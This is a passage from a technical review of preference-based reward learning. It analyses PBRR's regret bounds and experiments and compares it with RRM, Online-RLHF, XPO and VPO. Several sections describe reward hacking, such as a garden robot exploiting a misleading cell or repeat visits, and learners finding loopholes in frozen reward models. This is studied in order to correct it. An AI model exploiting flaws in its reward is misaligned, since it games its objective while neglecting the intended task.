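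The proxy is also almost right, since it ranks the best action second. In any problem with one decision, given perfect answers and the same correction rule, PBRR discards each action that is worse than the reference and stops at the highest-ranked one that isn't. It therefore finds the best action only if the proxy ranks that action above every other action at least as good as the reference, including the reference's own.

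Suppose the proxy ranks the 100 actions in a random order. If the reference takes the second-best action, PBRR finds the best action half the time, after discarding 33 others on average. If the reference takes the 50th best, PBRR discards about one action and has a 2% chance of finding the best. With a better reference, PBRR rules out more actions, so learning takes longer but ends with a better action.

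Real answers are also less reliable, so if actions 1 and 2 were close in true reward, PBRR would need several labels to be reasonably sure which is better.

### When beating the reference ends the learning

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give another example in which PBRR stops too early. The learner chooses between four destinations, and the reference always goes to destination 3. These numbers illustrate the problem:

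| Destination | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 (reference) | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 |

The learner goes to destination 1 first, loses the comparison with destination 3, and moves on to destination 4. People prefer destination 4 to the reference, as the proxy predicts, so the "agree" term discourages any change. The learner stays at a reward of 5 when it could have had 8. This happens even though the optimism assumption holds, since the proxy in this table never undervalues a destination. Comparisons with destination 3 can't show whether destination 2 is better than destination 4.

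Inconsistent answers might help here. The true rewards of destinations 4 and 3 differ by 2, so 12% of people would prefer destination 3, while the proxy predicts 0.2%. Over many comparisons, the unexpected answers would lower the proxy reward for destination 4. If it fell below 8, the learner would try destination 2. This is the information that $p(1-p)$ measures, and perfectly consistent judges would not provide it.

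### Switching to the most uncertain pair

To avoid getting stuck, the full version of PBRR can choose other pairs, using a method that Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, developed. Their learner repeats this cycle:

1. Estimate the feature weights from all answers so far, with a margin of error.
2. Keep every policy that could still be the best, given that margin.
3. Among these, choose the two policies that differ most in features that earlier comparisons have covered least.
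4. Run each policy once and have a person compare the runs.

As in other optimistic methods, a policy remains in contention until the data rule it out. The learner measures how much a pair could teach by

$$f(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \left\lVert \phi(\pi_1) - \phi(\pi_2) \right\rVert_{V^{-1}}, \qquad V = \kappa\lambda I + \sum_{\text{past pairs}} x x^{\top},$$

where $\phi(\pi)$ is a policy's average features and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps $V$ invertible. The sum in $V$ is the Fisher information from earlier without the factor $p(1-p)$. To allow for one-sided answers, the method uses the worst case, $\kappa$, which is one divided by the smallest possible $p(1-p)$. If returns can differ by as much as 10, $\kappa$ is about 22,000.

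In the garden, if two robots water different parts of the grid and each could still be the best, this method would eventually compare them, whether or not one of them is the reference.

PBRR compares the learner with the reference only if both could still be the best and the pair's $f$ is more than $1/C_1$ of the largest available. Otherwise, it uses the most uncertain pair. The designer chooses $C_1$. If $C_1$ is 2, for example, the reference pair must be more than half as informative as the most uncertain pair. If it is 1, PBRR always uses the most uncertain pair, as Pacchiano's method does. Setting $C_1$ to 0 turns the check off, so PBRR always compares the learner with the reference.

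### What the regret bound covers

For positive $C_1$ (at least 1 in the proof), Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that total regret after $T$ comparisons is at most of the order

$$C_1 \, \kappa \, d \, \sqrt{T},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, leaving out logarithms and the limits on the size of the weights and features. The proof assumes that return is a weighted sum of known features, that people's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the designer knows the limits on the weights and features. It also assumes that the learner knows how actions change the world. Without that knowledge, the bound has extra terms that depend on the number of states and actions, but it still grows with $\sqrt{T}$.

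The bound is $C_1$ times the bound for Pacchiano's method, so it limits how much PBRR can lose by using the reference pair but doesn't show that the reference speeds up learning.

Keeping a mediocre reference would make a $\sqrt{T}$ bound impossible. Pacchiano and colleagues count the average shortfall of the two policies in each comparison as regret. If the reference earns 1 less than the best policy, using it in 10,000 comparisons adds 5,000 to the total regret, and using it in 40,000 adds 20,000. This part of the regret quadruples, while a $\sqrt{T}$ bound allows the total only to about double. PBRR avoids this by dropping the reference once the data show that it can't be the best policy.

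The bound therefore doesn't apply to the main experiments, in which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set $C_1$ to 0 and used the reference in every comparison. They did this because finding every policy that could still be the best, and the most uncertain pair among them, is intractable with neural-network rewards.

A separate check of the bound used three randomly generated worlds with six states, three actions and four steps per run, small enough to list all 729 deterministic policies. Each proxy led to a policy in the bottom quarter by true return, and the reference was at the 40th percentile. Training lasted 50,000 comparisons and was repeated 20 times with $C_1$ at each of 1, 2 and 5. Regret in the second half of training grew more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. It can't grow that slowly if PBRR keeps using a reference this mediocre, so PBRR must have largely stopped using it by then.

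Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran the check with a margin of error a thousand times smaller than the one in the proof, because with the original margin the learner wouldn't have ruled out any policy in a practical amount of time. The learner still never ruled out the best policy, but the proof doesn't guarantee this with the smaller margin. The results support the reasoning behind the bound, but they don't show that its constants are useful.

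### A guarantee for a policy that has settled

For the version that always uses the reference, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that if retraining on the corrected reward leaves the policy unchanged from the previous round, that policy's true expected return is at least as high as the reference's.

In the previous round, people compared the policy's runs with the reference's, and the corrected reward is consistent with all their answers. The policy is optimal under that reward, so the reward ranks each of the policy's runs at least as high as every reference run. People's answers must therefore rank the runs the same way. If those answers are right, the policy is at least as good as the reference on average.

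This result doesn't need a linear reward, but its other assumptions are strong. The comparisons must include every run that either policy could produce, and the corrected reward must agree with every answer. Training must find the exact best policy for that reward, and the weights on the extra loss terms must shrink to zero. People must judge runs without error, based on how far each action fell short of the best one available, so that luck doesn't affect the judgment. If the same actions always have the same results and all runs start in the same place, this is equivalent to judging by return. Otherwise, people would have to recognize when a good decision turned out badly.

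Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that this analysis covers the version of PBRR in their experiments. The experiments do choose pairs in the way the analysis assumes, but the simulated judges ranked runs by return, sometimes made mistakes, and compared only a sample of the possible runs. The theorem is better read as an explanation of why the method might work than as a guarantee for those results.

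The theorem also doesn't show that the policy will ever settle, or how many bad policies the learner will run before it does. It guarantees only that the final policy will do at least as well as the reference. If the reference policy is for a robot to stand still in the garden, the final policy may do no better than that.

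## What experiments found when reference trajectories were added to preference collection

The theorem doesn't show how many labels PBRR needs, or whether another use of the same reference policy would work better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied both questions in four simulators. PBRR used the reference only as the opponent in comparisons. One competing method added reference runs to a pool and requested labels for the pairs on which its reward models' predictions differed most. Another used the reference as both opponent and anchor. PBRR did at least as well as the competing methods on every task, but it differed from them in ways unrelated to the reference.

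### Four tasks and a simulated judge

Each task has a proxy reward that leads the learner to the wrong behaviour. In the pandemic task, the learner can tighten, loosen or maintain a lockdown at each step. The proxy leaves out the political damage that restrictions cause, so the learner keeps them strict even when infections are low. The other three proxies, described earlier, favour cheap insulin treatment, fast traffic instead of short journeys, and the garden cell that makes every plant look watered. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues moved the garden's plants to make that task harder than the original.

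Three of the reference policies imitate existing strategies or control rules, and the fourth has a robot water three of the garden's nine plants.

| Task | Steps per run | Runs compared, per policy | Labels per round | Runs used to train the learner, per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 100 | 19 | 361 | about 1,000 |
| Traffic | 300 | 19 | 361 | about 27,000 |
| Insulin | 5,760 | 39 | 1,521 | about 260 |
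| Pandemic | 192 | 79 | 6,241 | about 2,000 |

The last column assumes that the published batch sizes count steps. Comparisons in the insulin task used thirds of runs because whole runs took too much memory.

A program supplied all the labels. It looked up the true returns of two runs and chose between them with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model. Paying human experts for this many labels would have been very expensive. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues allowed for 750 labels an hour on 1.7-second clips in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). At that rate, labelling one round would take half an hour for the garden task and more than eight hours for the pandemic task, and judging whole runs would take longer still.

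### One reference policy, several uses

| Method | Reward | Pairs to label | Anchored to the reference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBRR | Corrects the proxy | Learner against reference | No |
| Online-RLHF | Learned from scratch | Most uncertain pairs in a pool of learner and reference runs | No |
| Online-State-Constraint | Learned from scratch | Learner against reference | Yes |
| Residual Reward Modeling (RRM) | Corrects the proxy | Most uncertain pairs of learner runs | No |
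| RRM + State-Constraint | Corrects the proxy | Learner against reference | Yes |

Online-RLHF is Christiano and colleagues' method with five reward models and reference runs in the pool. It can choose among up to 200 learner runs per round, whereas PBRR's labels in the garden cover only 19, so PBRR had less varied data.

It is unclear whether RRM's pool includes reference runs. An appendix describes the method as the same as Online-RLHF apart from the correction, which would mean that it also includes them, but the main text and the analysis of the garden describe it as sampling only from the learner.

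Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the true reward, which no real designer would have, to choose the type and strength of the penalty. This gave the anchored methods an advantage. However, they chose the penalty for a learner that maximizes the original proxy. As labels improve the reward, the learner needs less restraint, so a penalty that was right at the start may later be too restrictive.

### PBRR against its rivals

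The main results scale returns so that the reference policy scores 0 and a learner trained on the true reward scores 1. After two rounds of labels, PBRR scored well above every other method in the pandemic, insulin and garden tasks and tied with Online-RLHF in the traffic task. With more labels, some methods caught up, but none finished ahead of PBRR on any task. PBRR's learners also beat the reference policy on all four tasks, which suggests that comparing a learner with a mediocre policy need not limit it to that policy's level.

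These results come from three runs of each method, which is few for algorithms whose results vary so much. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later added six more runs of each, mostly with fewer rounds, and averaged the middle five of the nine scores. On every task except traffic, PBRR significantly outperformed every competing method in at least one round, and none significantly outperformed it on any task after labelling began.

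From the second round on, PBRR's average was at least as high as every competing method's in every round of all four tasks. This is stronger evidence than a lead in a single round, which is easier to achieve when there are several rounds.

Dropping the worst scores makes sense for comparing typical performance, but it could hide a safety problem. A method that failed disastrously in two repetitions out of nine could get the same average as one that never failed. The main graphs also cut off scores at −1. On this scale, a learner with no penalty would score about −18, based on the insulin scores that Laidlaw and colleagues reported. The appendix plots the returns without the cut-off.

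### Why the pooled method kept swinging

Online-RLHF often got worse after receiving more labels, then recovered. In the garden, after about 1,800 labels, its data included many pairs in which the robot that visited more plants won. It learned to reward the robot for every entry into a cell with a plant, although the true reward counts only the first visit. The next robot therefore stayed at one plant and collected the learned reward repeatedly.

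Those runs could then be compared, and the answers presumably corrected the mistake until the learner found another. A designer who can't see the true reward couldn't tell which round had produced the good policy, so a high score in some rounds has little practical use.

PBRR didn't make this mistake, but the reference may have contributed little to that. The garden's proxy already rewards watering correctly, and its only fault is the extra reward for the cell that makes plants look watered. PBRR was therefore given the rule about first visits, which Online-RLHF had to learn from labels.

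### Corrections confined to one part of the garden

RRM used the same proxy as PBRR, so its failure in the garden, described earlier, is better evidence about the effect of the reference. RRM's runs covered at most three of the nine plants, so the labels contained no information about the other six.

PBRR's first robot behaves the same way, because both methods begin by maximizing the same proxy. But PBRR compares that robot's runs with those of a reference policy that waters three different plants elsewhere in the grid. Together, the two sets of runs cover six of the nine plants. PBRR can still reach the other three by lowering the reward for the misleading cell and keeping the proxy's reward for watering.

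Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested RRM with PBRR's loss function. This modified RRM still needed more labels than PBRR in the garden, pandemic and insulin tasks. This is the best evidence in the paper that the reference runs themselves help, since both methods corrected the same proxy with the same loss. In traffic, the modified RRM did as well as PBRR, so comparisons with the reference seem to have added little there.

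RRM did much better in its inventors' own experiments. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) tested it on eight simulated robot tasks, such as opening a door and walking. The proxies were hand-written, generated by a language model or learned from demonstrations, and all three kinds generally made learning faster than starting without a proxy. In a button-pressing task, fine-tuning a reward learned from demonstrations stalled at 20% success, while keeping that reward fixed and learning a correction to it reached 100%. The paper also reports faster learning on a physical robot arm.

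The difference is probably due to the quality of the proxies. A typical hand-written proxy in Cao and colleagues' experiments rewards the arm for getting close to an object and for moving the object towards its goal. A robot that maximizes this proxy already makes progress, so its own runs differ in useful ways, and Cao and colleagues note that such runs are easier for people to judge. A good enough proxy can therefore provide the informative early behaviour that PBRR gets from a reference.

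The limit on the size of RRM's correction may also have hurt it in the garden and the other reward-hacking tasks. Cao and colleagues restrict the correction at each step to between −1 and 1, after rescaling the proxy to a similar size. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept this restriction in their version. If a proxy gives much more than 1 per step for bad behaviour, a correction of that size can't cancel it, whichever pairs people compare.

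### Changing one part at a time

PBRR and RRM + State-Constraint both correct the proxy reward and compare the learner with the reference, but only RRM + State-Constraint penalizes the learner for moving away from the reference. When both use PBRR's loss, comparing them isolates the effect of this penalty fairly well. PBRR learned from fewer labels on every task except traffic, so the penalty seems to have done more harm than good, at least with references this mediocre and a fixed penalty.

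A moving anchor didn't help much either. In this version, each round's policy became the reference for the next round. Because the reference was also the opponent, this also removed the original policy from later comparisons, so the experiment can't show what would happen if the anchor moved while people kept comparing the learner with the original reference.

On all four tasks, PBRR was less stable and earned less reward when its loss was replaced with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, because the reward model gave too much reward to whatever the reference did. Removing only one of the loss's two extra terms made a difference in two tasks. The term for pairs that the proxy ranks correctly mattered more in the pandemic task, and the term for pairs that it ranks wrongly mattered more in the insulin task.

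Another experiment replaced half of the learner–reference pairs with pairs of learner runs. This slowed early progress in the garden and pandemic tasks and made performance fall in later rounds of the insulin task, but in the pandemic task the mixed version eventually overtook ordinary PBRR. The reference may be most useful early on, because once a learner reliably beats it, further wins add little information, while two good learner runs may still differ in ways that people care about.

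It would be reasonable to ask whether Online-RLHF just needed a better way to explore. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried two, which they added to the reference runs already in the pool:

- Before any labelling, train a separate policy to visit as many different states as possible, and add its runs to the pool.
- Do the same, and also give the learner a bonus for reaching states where the reward models disagree. The bonus shrinks to zero by the time half the labels have been collected.

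PBRR still did better in the early rounds on every task except traffic, where it tied with the version with the bonus. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that novelty is a poor guide when most of what a learner could try is bad. There are many ways to give a diabetic patient the wrong dose, and a learner that tried them all would learn little about the right one and would endanger a real patient.

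PBRR also worked with proxies that undervalue good behaviour, even though its loss assumes that they don't. One version of the garden's proxy penalized the robot for visiting three of the nine plants. PBRR needed more labels than before but still came close to the best possible return. In a traffic task whose proxy left out the reward for speed, one round of labels was enough.

Policies trained from scratch on the repaired rewards did well in the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks. Longer training helped in the pandemic task, but much longer training made the insulin policy worse. The repaired insulin reward evidently still had faults that a policy could learn to exploit with more training.

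### Reliable judges and uncounted harm

The simulated judge made mistakes only when two runs had similar returns, but human judges are less predictable. In Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments, people mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs, and their idea of good play sometimes differed from the game's score. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they penalized deaths, which do not affect the score, and the learner became passive.

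Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested noisier labels only in the garden. Increasing the noise setting by 10% made no difference. Doubling it made PBRR perform worse. At the doubled setting, a judge who had been right about a pair 90% of the time was right 75% of the time. This kind of noise causes almost no errors on obvious comparisons, so it doesn't reproduce the careless mistakes that people make.

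The judge also gave each step 1% less weight than the one before. In an insulin comparison covering 1,920 steps, about 99% of the weight falls on the first 460. A doctor would be unlikely to ignore most of a patient's record, and this discounting could hide harms such as slow drifts in glucose.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured the returns of trained policies but not the harm done while training them, which is the main gap in their evidence on safe exploration. PBRR ran its reward-hacking learners in the simulators to get labels, and the reference runs didn't replace any of the learners' runs.

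Counting harm during training might change the ranking of the methods. An anchored learner with a lower final return may have stayed close to the reference throughout training, while PBRR let its learner follow the current reward even far from the reference. The insulin simulator records patient deaths, so reporting deaths per round would be a good start.

### Demonstrations in Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues had already tried something similar in 2018, using recordings of a human player instead of a reference policy. In nine Atari games, they trained a network to imitate the player and then improved it using comparisons. In some experiments, they paired clips of the imitator with clips of the human and automatically labelled the human's clip as better. When training started with 500 ordinary labels, this added 1,000 automatic ones.

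The automatic labels helped in *Private Eye*, *Hero* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are hard to find by chance. With comparisons alone, the learner made no progress in *Private Eye* or *Montezuma's Revenge*, which is consistent with RRM's results in the garden. Across all nine games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

Poor demonstrations lowered the learner's scores. In *Breakout*, the human demonstrator never used the best strategy, tunneling through the wall and bouncing the ball behind it, and the automatic labels reduced the learner's score. In the racing game *Enduro*, the human averaged 641 points. A learner without demonstrations reached about 1,600, while one with demonstrations and automatic labels reached about 1,200.

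PBRR avoids part of this problem by asking for a judgement on each pair, so the reference can be ranked below the learner's trajectory. An automatic label in the human's favour is wrong whenever the learner has done better. Ibarz and colleagues' learner also had a permanent incentive to rank the human's actions above others. When they gradually removed this incentive, scores rose in *Enduro* but fell in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. As with an anchor, the right strength for the incentive depended on how good the human was.

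They also tried comparisons between two human clips, which made no difference. This fits the idea that a reference is useful because it contrasts with the learner. Continued labelling was also important. When they froze a finished reward model and trained a new learner on it, the learner found loopholes in three games, and its score fell while its predicted reward rose. When labelling continued throughout training, people could mark such behaviour down once it appeared.

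### Asking about runs near the current policy

Other researchers have argued that the best comparisons involve behaviour close to what the learner does now. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that choosing comparisons to improve the reward model as a whole doesn't necessarily improve the policy, because the reward model can become more accurate on behaviour that the learner no longer produces.

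Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also apply this idea to exploration in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They find that reward models are reliable on familiar trajectories but make mistakes on unfamiliar ones, and that mistakes near the current policy are the most harmful because they misdirect its next update. Their method, Proximal Policy Exploration, has the learner explore poorly covered regions close to its current behaviour, then collects preferences on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar trajectories. In simulated control tasks, it needed less feedback and less experience than the methods they compared it with.

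PBRR follows half of Zhu and colleagues' advice, since one run in every pair comes from the current learner. The other comes from a fixed policy that may behave very differently from the learner. When the learner is exploiting a bad proxy, this difference helps, because behaviour similar to the learner's probably has the same fault. RRM's robot could have explored every route to the misleading cell without discovering the plants at the top of the garden. Zhu and colleagues' advice looks better later in training, and the pandemic experiment with pairs of learner runs also suggests this. Starting with comparisons to the reference and gradually shifting to nearby comparisons would be worth testing.

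The evidence for choosing pairs by the reward model's uncertainty alone is weaker. Ibarz and colleagues found it no better than picking clips at random. In *LEMUR* (2026), a study of learning from several judges, it helped only modestly, and the amount of behaviour in each comparison mattered more. This supports PBRR's use of whole runs, although longer runs also make it harder to tell which part of the reward is wrong. *OPRIDE* (2026), which works from stored data, suggests that uncertainty is a weak guide because reward models may disagree most about situations that the best policy would never enter. It therefore looks for comparisons that reveal which policy is best instead of trying to learn the whole reward.

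Some newer methods use uncertainty to decide how the learner behaves. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains several models of the reward, the environment and long-term value, then plans actions that look either rewarding or informative. Its learner starts without demonstrations or other earlier data, and on average it learned simulated robot-arm tasks from less experience than the methods it was compared with. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses randomized exploration, which avoids the heavy calculations that optimistic methods need, and chooses batches of pairs using experimental design theory. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues switched off PBRR's own search for uncertain pairs because of those calculations, so a randomized version might be a practical replacement.

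PBRR wasn't compared with either method, so we don't yet know whether good exploration would make the reference unnecessary on these four tasks. Both methods would also be hard to use where mistakes have serious consequences. Nabail and colleagues' planner favors actions whose effects it can't predict and carries them out in the real environment.

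## Language models: comparing new responses with those of the original model

When developers train a language model on comparisons, the reference is usually the supervised fine-tuned model that training starts from. Its main weakness is its *coverage*, the probability it gives to the behaviour people need to judge. This probability can be very low for the best response. Some researchers ask people to compare the learner's new responses with those of the original model. Others have proved that such comparisons can become nearly useless once the learner is clearly better than the original.

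### Training on comparisons directly

Most methods in this debate build on *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains the language model on people's choices without fitting a separate reward model. It does this by running the formula for the best anchored policy backwards. If $\pi$ is the best policy for some reward under a penalty of weight $\beta$, then the reward of any response $y$ is

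$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + V,$$

where $V$ is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward, so $V$ cancels. DPO therefore treats the logarithm as the model's implied reward and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-)}\right),$$

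where $y_+$ is the response people preferred, $y_-$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. For example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training makes one response ten times as likely as it was under the reference, while another stays the same. The model then implies that the first is better by $0.1 \times \log 10$, or 0.23. To imply a difference of 1, it would have to make the response 22,000 times as likely.

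Ordinary DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while online DPO collects new ones during training. It trains the model on all the comparisons so far, draws two responses to a new prompt from that model, asks a judge which is better, and repeats.

This is the passive exploration that, as described earlier, can take exponentially many rounds in Xie and colleagues' worst case. In their proof, one response has a reward of 1 and the other 0.5, and at $\beta = 0.01$ the reference policy gives the better one about once in 268,000 times. Nearly every pair therefore contains the worse response twice. Such a pair has the same loss under every policy, so training on it doesn't change the model. After 134,000 rounds, there is still a 37% chance that the better response has never appeared.

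### One response from each model

Xie and colleagues' remedy is Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO). It starts with the reference policy and repeats three steps:

1. Take a prompt and draw one response from the current model and one from the reference.
2. Ask a judge which is better, and add the answer to the data.
3. Train the next model to minimize the DPO loss on all the data plus an exploration term.

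The full objective is

$$\min_\pi \; \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}^{(i)} \; + \; \alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i),$$

where the $\tilde y_i$ are the reference's responses so far and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the exploration bonus. At the end, the algorithm returns whichever of its models does best on validation data.

The added term favours models that give the reference's responses less often. This is a form of optimism because such models imply a higher $V$, which in the DPO formula is the value of the best anchored policy (its reward minus the penalty). Suppose a reference response has a reward of 0 and the new model gives it a tenth as often as before. At $\beta = 0.1$, the formula gives $V = 0.23$, so the model implicitly estimates that a policy with that value is available. Of two models that fit people's answers equally well, XPO picks the one that implies the higher value.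 The learner gets more reward if that estimate is right, and the new comparisons should correct it if it is wrong.

In the two-response example, XPO finds the best policy after one round. The first pair almost certainly contains the worse response twice, so the DPO loss is equal for every policy. The choice then depends only on the bonus, which is largest for the policy that gives the worse response least often.

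The learner escapes the reference this easily because the example lets it choose between only two policies, the reference and the best one. A real language model can move away from the reference in countless ways, most of which produce nonsense. DPO's built-in penalty keeps the learner near the reference while the bonus pushes it away, so the result depends heavily on the balance between $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

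### Why the learner shouldn't write both responses

Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization (VPO), a method from the same year, keeps the bonus but draws both responses from the learner. Li and Yan (2025) show how this can fail in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*.

Their example has three possible answers, worth 1, 0 and 0, and a reference policy that gives each a third of the time. VPO's bonus favours answers that might be much better than those of a fixed comparison policy, which here mostly gives the best answer. The first pair has a 4 in 9 chance of containing only poor answers. The data then don't show how the poor answers compare with the best one, so the bonus leads the learner to rate them far higher and almost stop giving the best one. After that, it keeps comparing the two poor answers with each other, which cannot correct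 the mistake.

If the largest possible reward $r_{\max}$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the learner gives the best answer less than once in 22,000 times. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, the learner falls short of the best policy by at least 0.5 in every round from the second to round $\frac{1}{2}\exp(r_{\max}/\beta)$, which is about 11,000 here. The proof requires $r_{\max}/\beta$ to be at least 3.

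The reference's coverage is excellent in this example, so poor coverage can't explain the failure. If one response in each pair came from the reference, the best answer would appear in at least a third of the pairs. Xie and colleagues give the same reason for XPO's design, saying that drawing both responses from the learner can prevent it from exploring properly even when the reference covers the good responses well.

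### What XPO's guarantee covers

Older guarantees for RLHF depend on how well the reference policy covers the responses that other policies might give. A common measure of this coverage is the largest ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over all responses and all policies the learner might choose. In the two-response example with $\beta = 0.01$, this ratio is about 268,000.

XPO's guarantee uses *coverability* instead, which is the smallest value of that ratio that any single distribution $\mu$ could achieve in place of the reference:

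$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_\mu \; \max_{\pi,\, y} \; \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

A coin flip between the two responses gives each a probability of one half, so $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at most 2. The learner doesn't have to know or use this distribution. With high probability, after $T$ comparisons, the returned policy falls short of the best by at most the order of

$$(V_{\max} + R_{\max})\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}} \log |\Pi|}{T}},$$

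leaving out factors that are logarithmic in $T$ and the failure probability. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. $V_{\max}$ limits how far any of them may depart from the reference, because the proof assumes that $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ stays between $-V_{\max}/\beta$ and $V_{\max}/\beta$.

This last assumption means that the original model's coverage still matters. If $V_{\max}$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, no response can become more than 22,000 times as likely as it was under the original model. If the original model gives the best response once in a billion, the learner can give it at most once in about 45,000. A larger $V_{\max}$ or a smaller $\beta$ would raise this limit. However, a larger $V_{\max}$ loosens the guarantee, and Xie and colleagues expect optimization to get harder as $\beta$ shrinks.

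The proof also assumes that the best policy is among those the learner can choose and that training finds the exact minimum of a non-convex objective. It further assumes that the effect of each action does not depend on chance. Writing a single response meets this condition, because adding a word to a text always produces the same longer text. A robot in a changing environment doesn't meet it, and neither does a chatbot whose user might reply in several ways.

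Coverability may also be enormous for a language model, since in the worst case it equals the number of possible responses. It is smaller if the available policies tend to favour the same responses, but this is hard to measure for a real model.

### An experiment with a different pairing

Xie and colleagues tested XPO by training a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. Training had three rounds, each with a large batch of prompts and two responses per prompt. Another model, rather than people, judged the responses. The table compares training with and without the exploration bonus. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure the quality of chat responses, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

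| Round | Bonus | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| 1 | No | 23.3 | 19.2 | 77.8 |
| 1 | Yes | 22.1 | 18.7 | 76.6 |
| 2 | No | 23.7 | 20.1 | 72.1 |
| 2 | Yes | 24.7 | 23.2 | 75.5 |
| 3 | No | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| 3 | Yes | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |

After three rounds, the bonus had raised the chat scores by 2.0 and 2.3 points. That isn't strong evidence, because Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can change these scores by 3 or 4 points. The model trained with the bonus also did better on all five academic benchmarks in their main results, including GSM8K, but slightly worse on all four benchmarks in the appendix.

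They also compared XPO with a model from an earlier project that used the same starting model and prompts. That project generated eight responses per prompt, four times as many as XPO, and compared the best with the worst. Its model scored higher than XPO on AlpacaEval 2 (31.7) and lower on Arena-Hard (23.1).

More importantly, the experiment didn't test the algorithm's pairing of new responses with the original model's. According to the appendix, both responses in each pair came from the current model, and the original model served only as the anchor. The bonus therefore lowered the probability of the current model's own recent responses instead of the original model's. It was also very small, and Xie and colleagues set it to zero in the third round, so any gain in that round came from the effects of the earlier rounds. The results are mild evidence for the bonus.

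In the version published at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, Xie and colleagues describe the paper's focus as purely theoretical and leave the experiment out of the main text.

### When the opponent is too easy to beat

The reference can also be too weak an opponent. In another of Li and Yan's examples, the three possible answers are worth 0, 10 and 8 when the maximum reward is 10. The reference gives the worthless answer with probability $1 - 2/\kappa$ and each of the other two with probability $1/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is at least 4. If $\kappa$ is 1,000, it gives a good answer about once in 500 times.

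The learner soon finds that both good answers beat the worthless one. It then has to work out which of the two is better, and the reference is little help with this. The last column of this table shows how much information one label contains about the difference in reward, calculated using the factor $p(1-p)$ from the earlier formula.

| Answers compared | Better one preferred | Information in one label |
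|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 99.995% | 0.000045 |
| 8 and 0 | 99.97% | 0.00034 |
| 10 and 8 | 88% | 0.105 |

If five people compare the good answers directly, the majority picks the better one 99% of the time. If they instead compare each good answer with the worthless one, the only evidence of which is better is how often each loses. The answer worth 10 loses about once in 22,000 comparisons, and the answer worth 8 about once in 3,000. Even this difference would be hard to detect if people answered at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, because the two answers would then lose 5.00% and 5.03% of their comparisons.

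Li and Yan turn this into a lower bound for methods that draw one response from the learner and the other from the reference. They count XPO among these, along with a similar method called SELM (Self-Exploring Language Models). Suppose $\beta$ is at most 1 and $\kappa$ is at most $\exp(r_{\max}/\beta)$. Then, for any initial policy and any positive bonus weight, there is a probability of at least 1/64 that the learner falls short of the best policy by at least 0.01 in every round after the first, up to round

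$$\min\left\{\kappa, \; \tfrac{1}{2}\exp(r_{\max})\right\}.$$

The shortfall here is in reward minus the anchor penalty.

Both constants are tiny, but the actual effect can be much larger. For example, suppose $\kappa = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.1$. As long as the reference gives only the worthless answer and the learner's answer always wins, the learner gives both good answers the maximum rating and produces each about half the time. Its shortfall is then about 0.93, and there is roughly an 11% chance that this continues for all 1,000 rounds the bound covers.

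The bound covers an exponentially long period only if $\kappa$ is exponentially large too. With $\kappa = 1{,}000$, the reference will probably have given a good answer by round 1,000, and the learner may have received the comparison it needs. The reference in this example is also very poor for a supervised fine-tuned model, since 99.8% of its answers are worthless. The example is more realistic for a hard mathematics problem that the original model almost always gets wrong than for an ordinary chat question.

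In this example, the learner would do better to write both responses. Once it has moved to the two good answers, half of its pairs would compare 10 with 8. In the VPO example, however, the reference supplied the answer that the learner had stopped giving. Which way of choosing pairs is better depends on whether the learner lacks evidence about an answer it has stopped giving or one it already gives.

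### How both theorems can be true

XPO's guarantee and the lower bound seem to conflict. The three-answer example has a coverability of at most 3, so XPO should learn it easily, yet the lower bound implies that XPO stays stuck for thousands of rounds when $\kappa$ is large.

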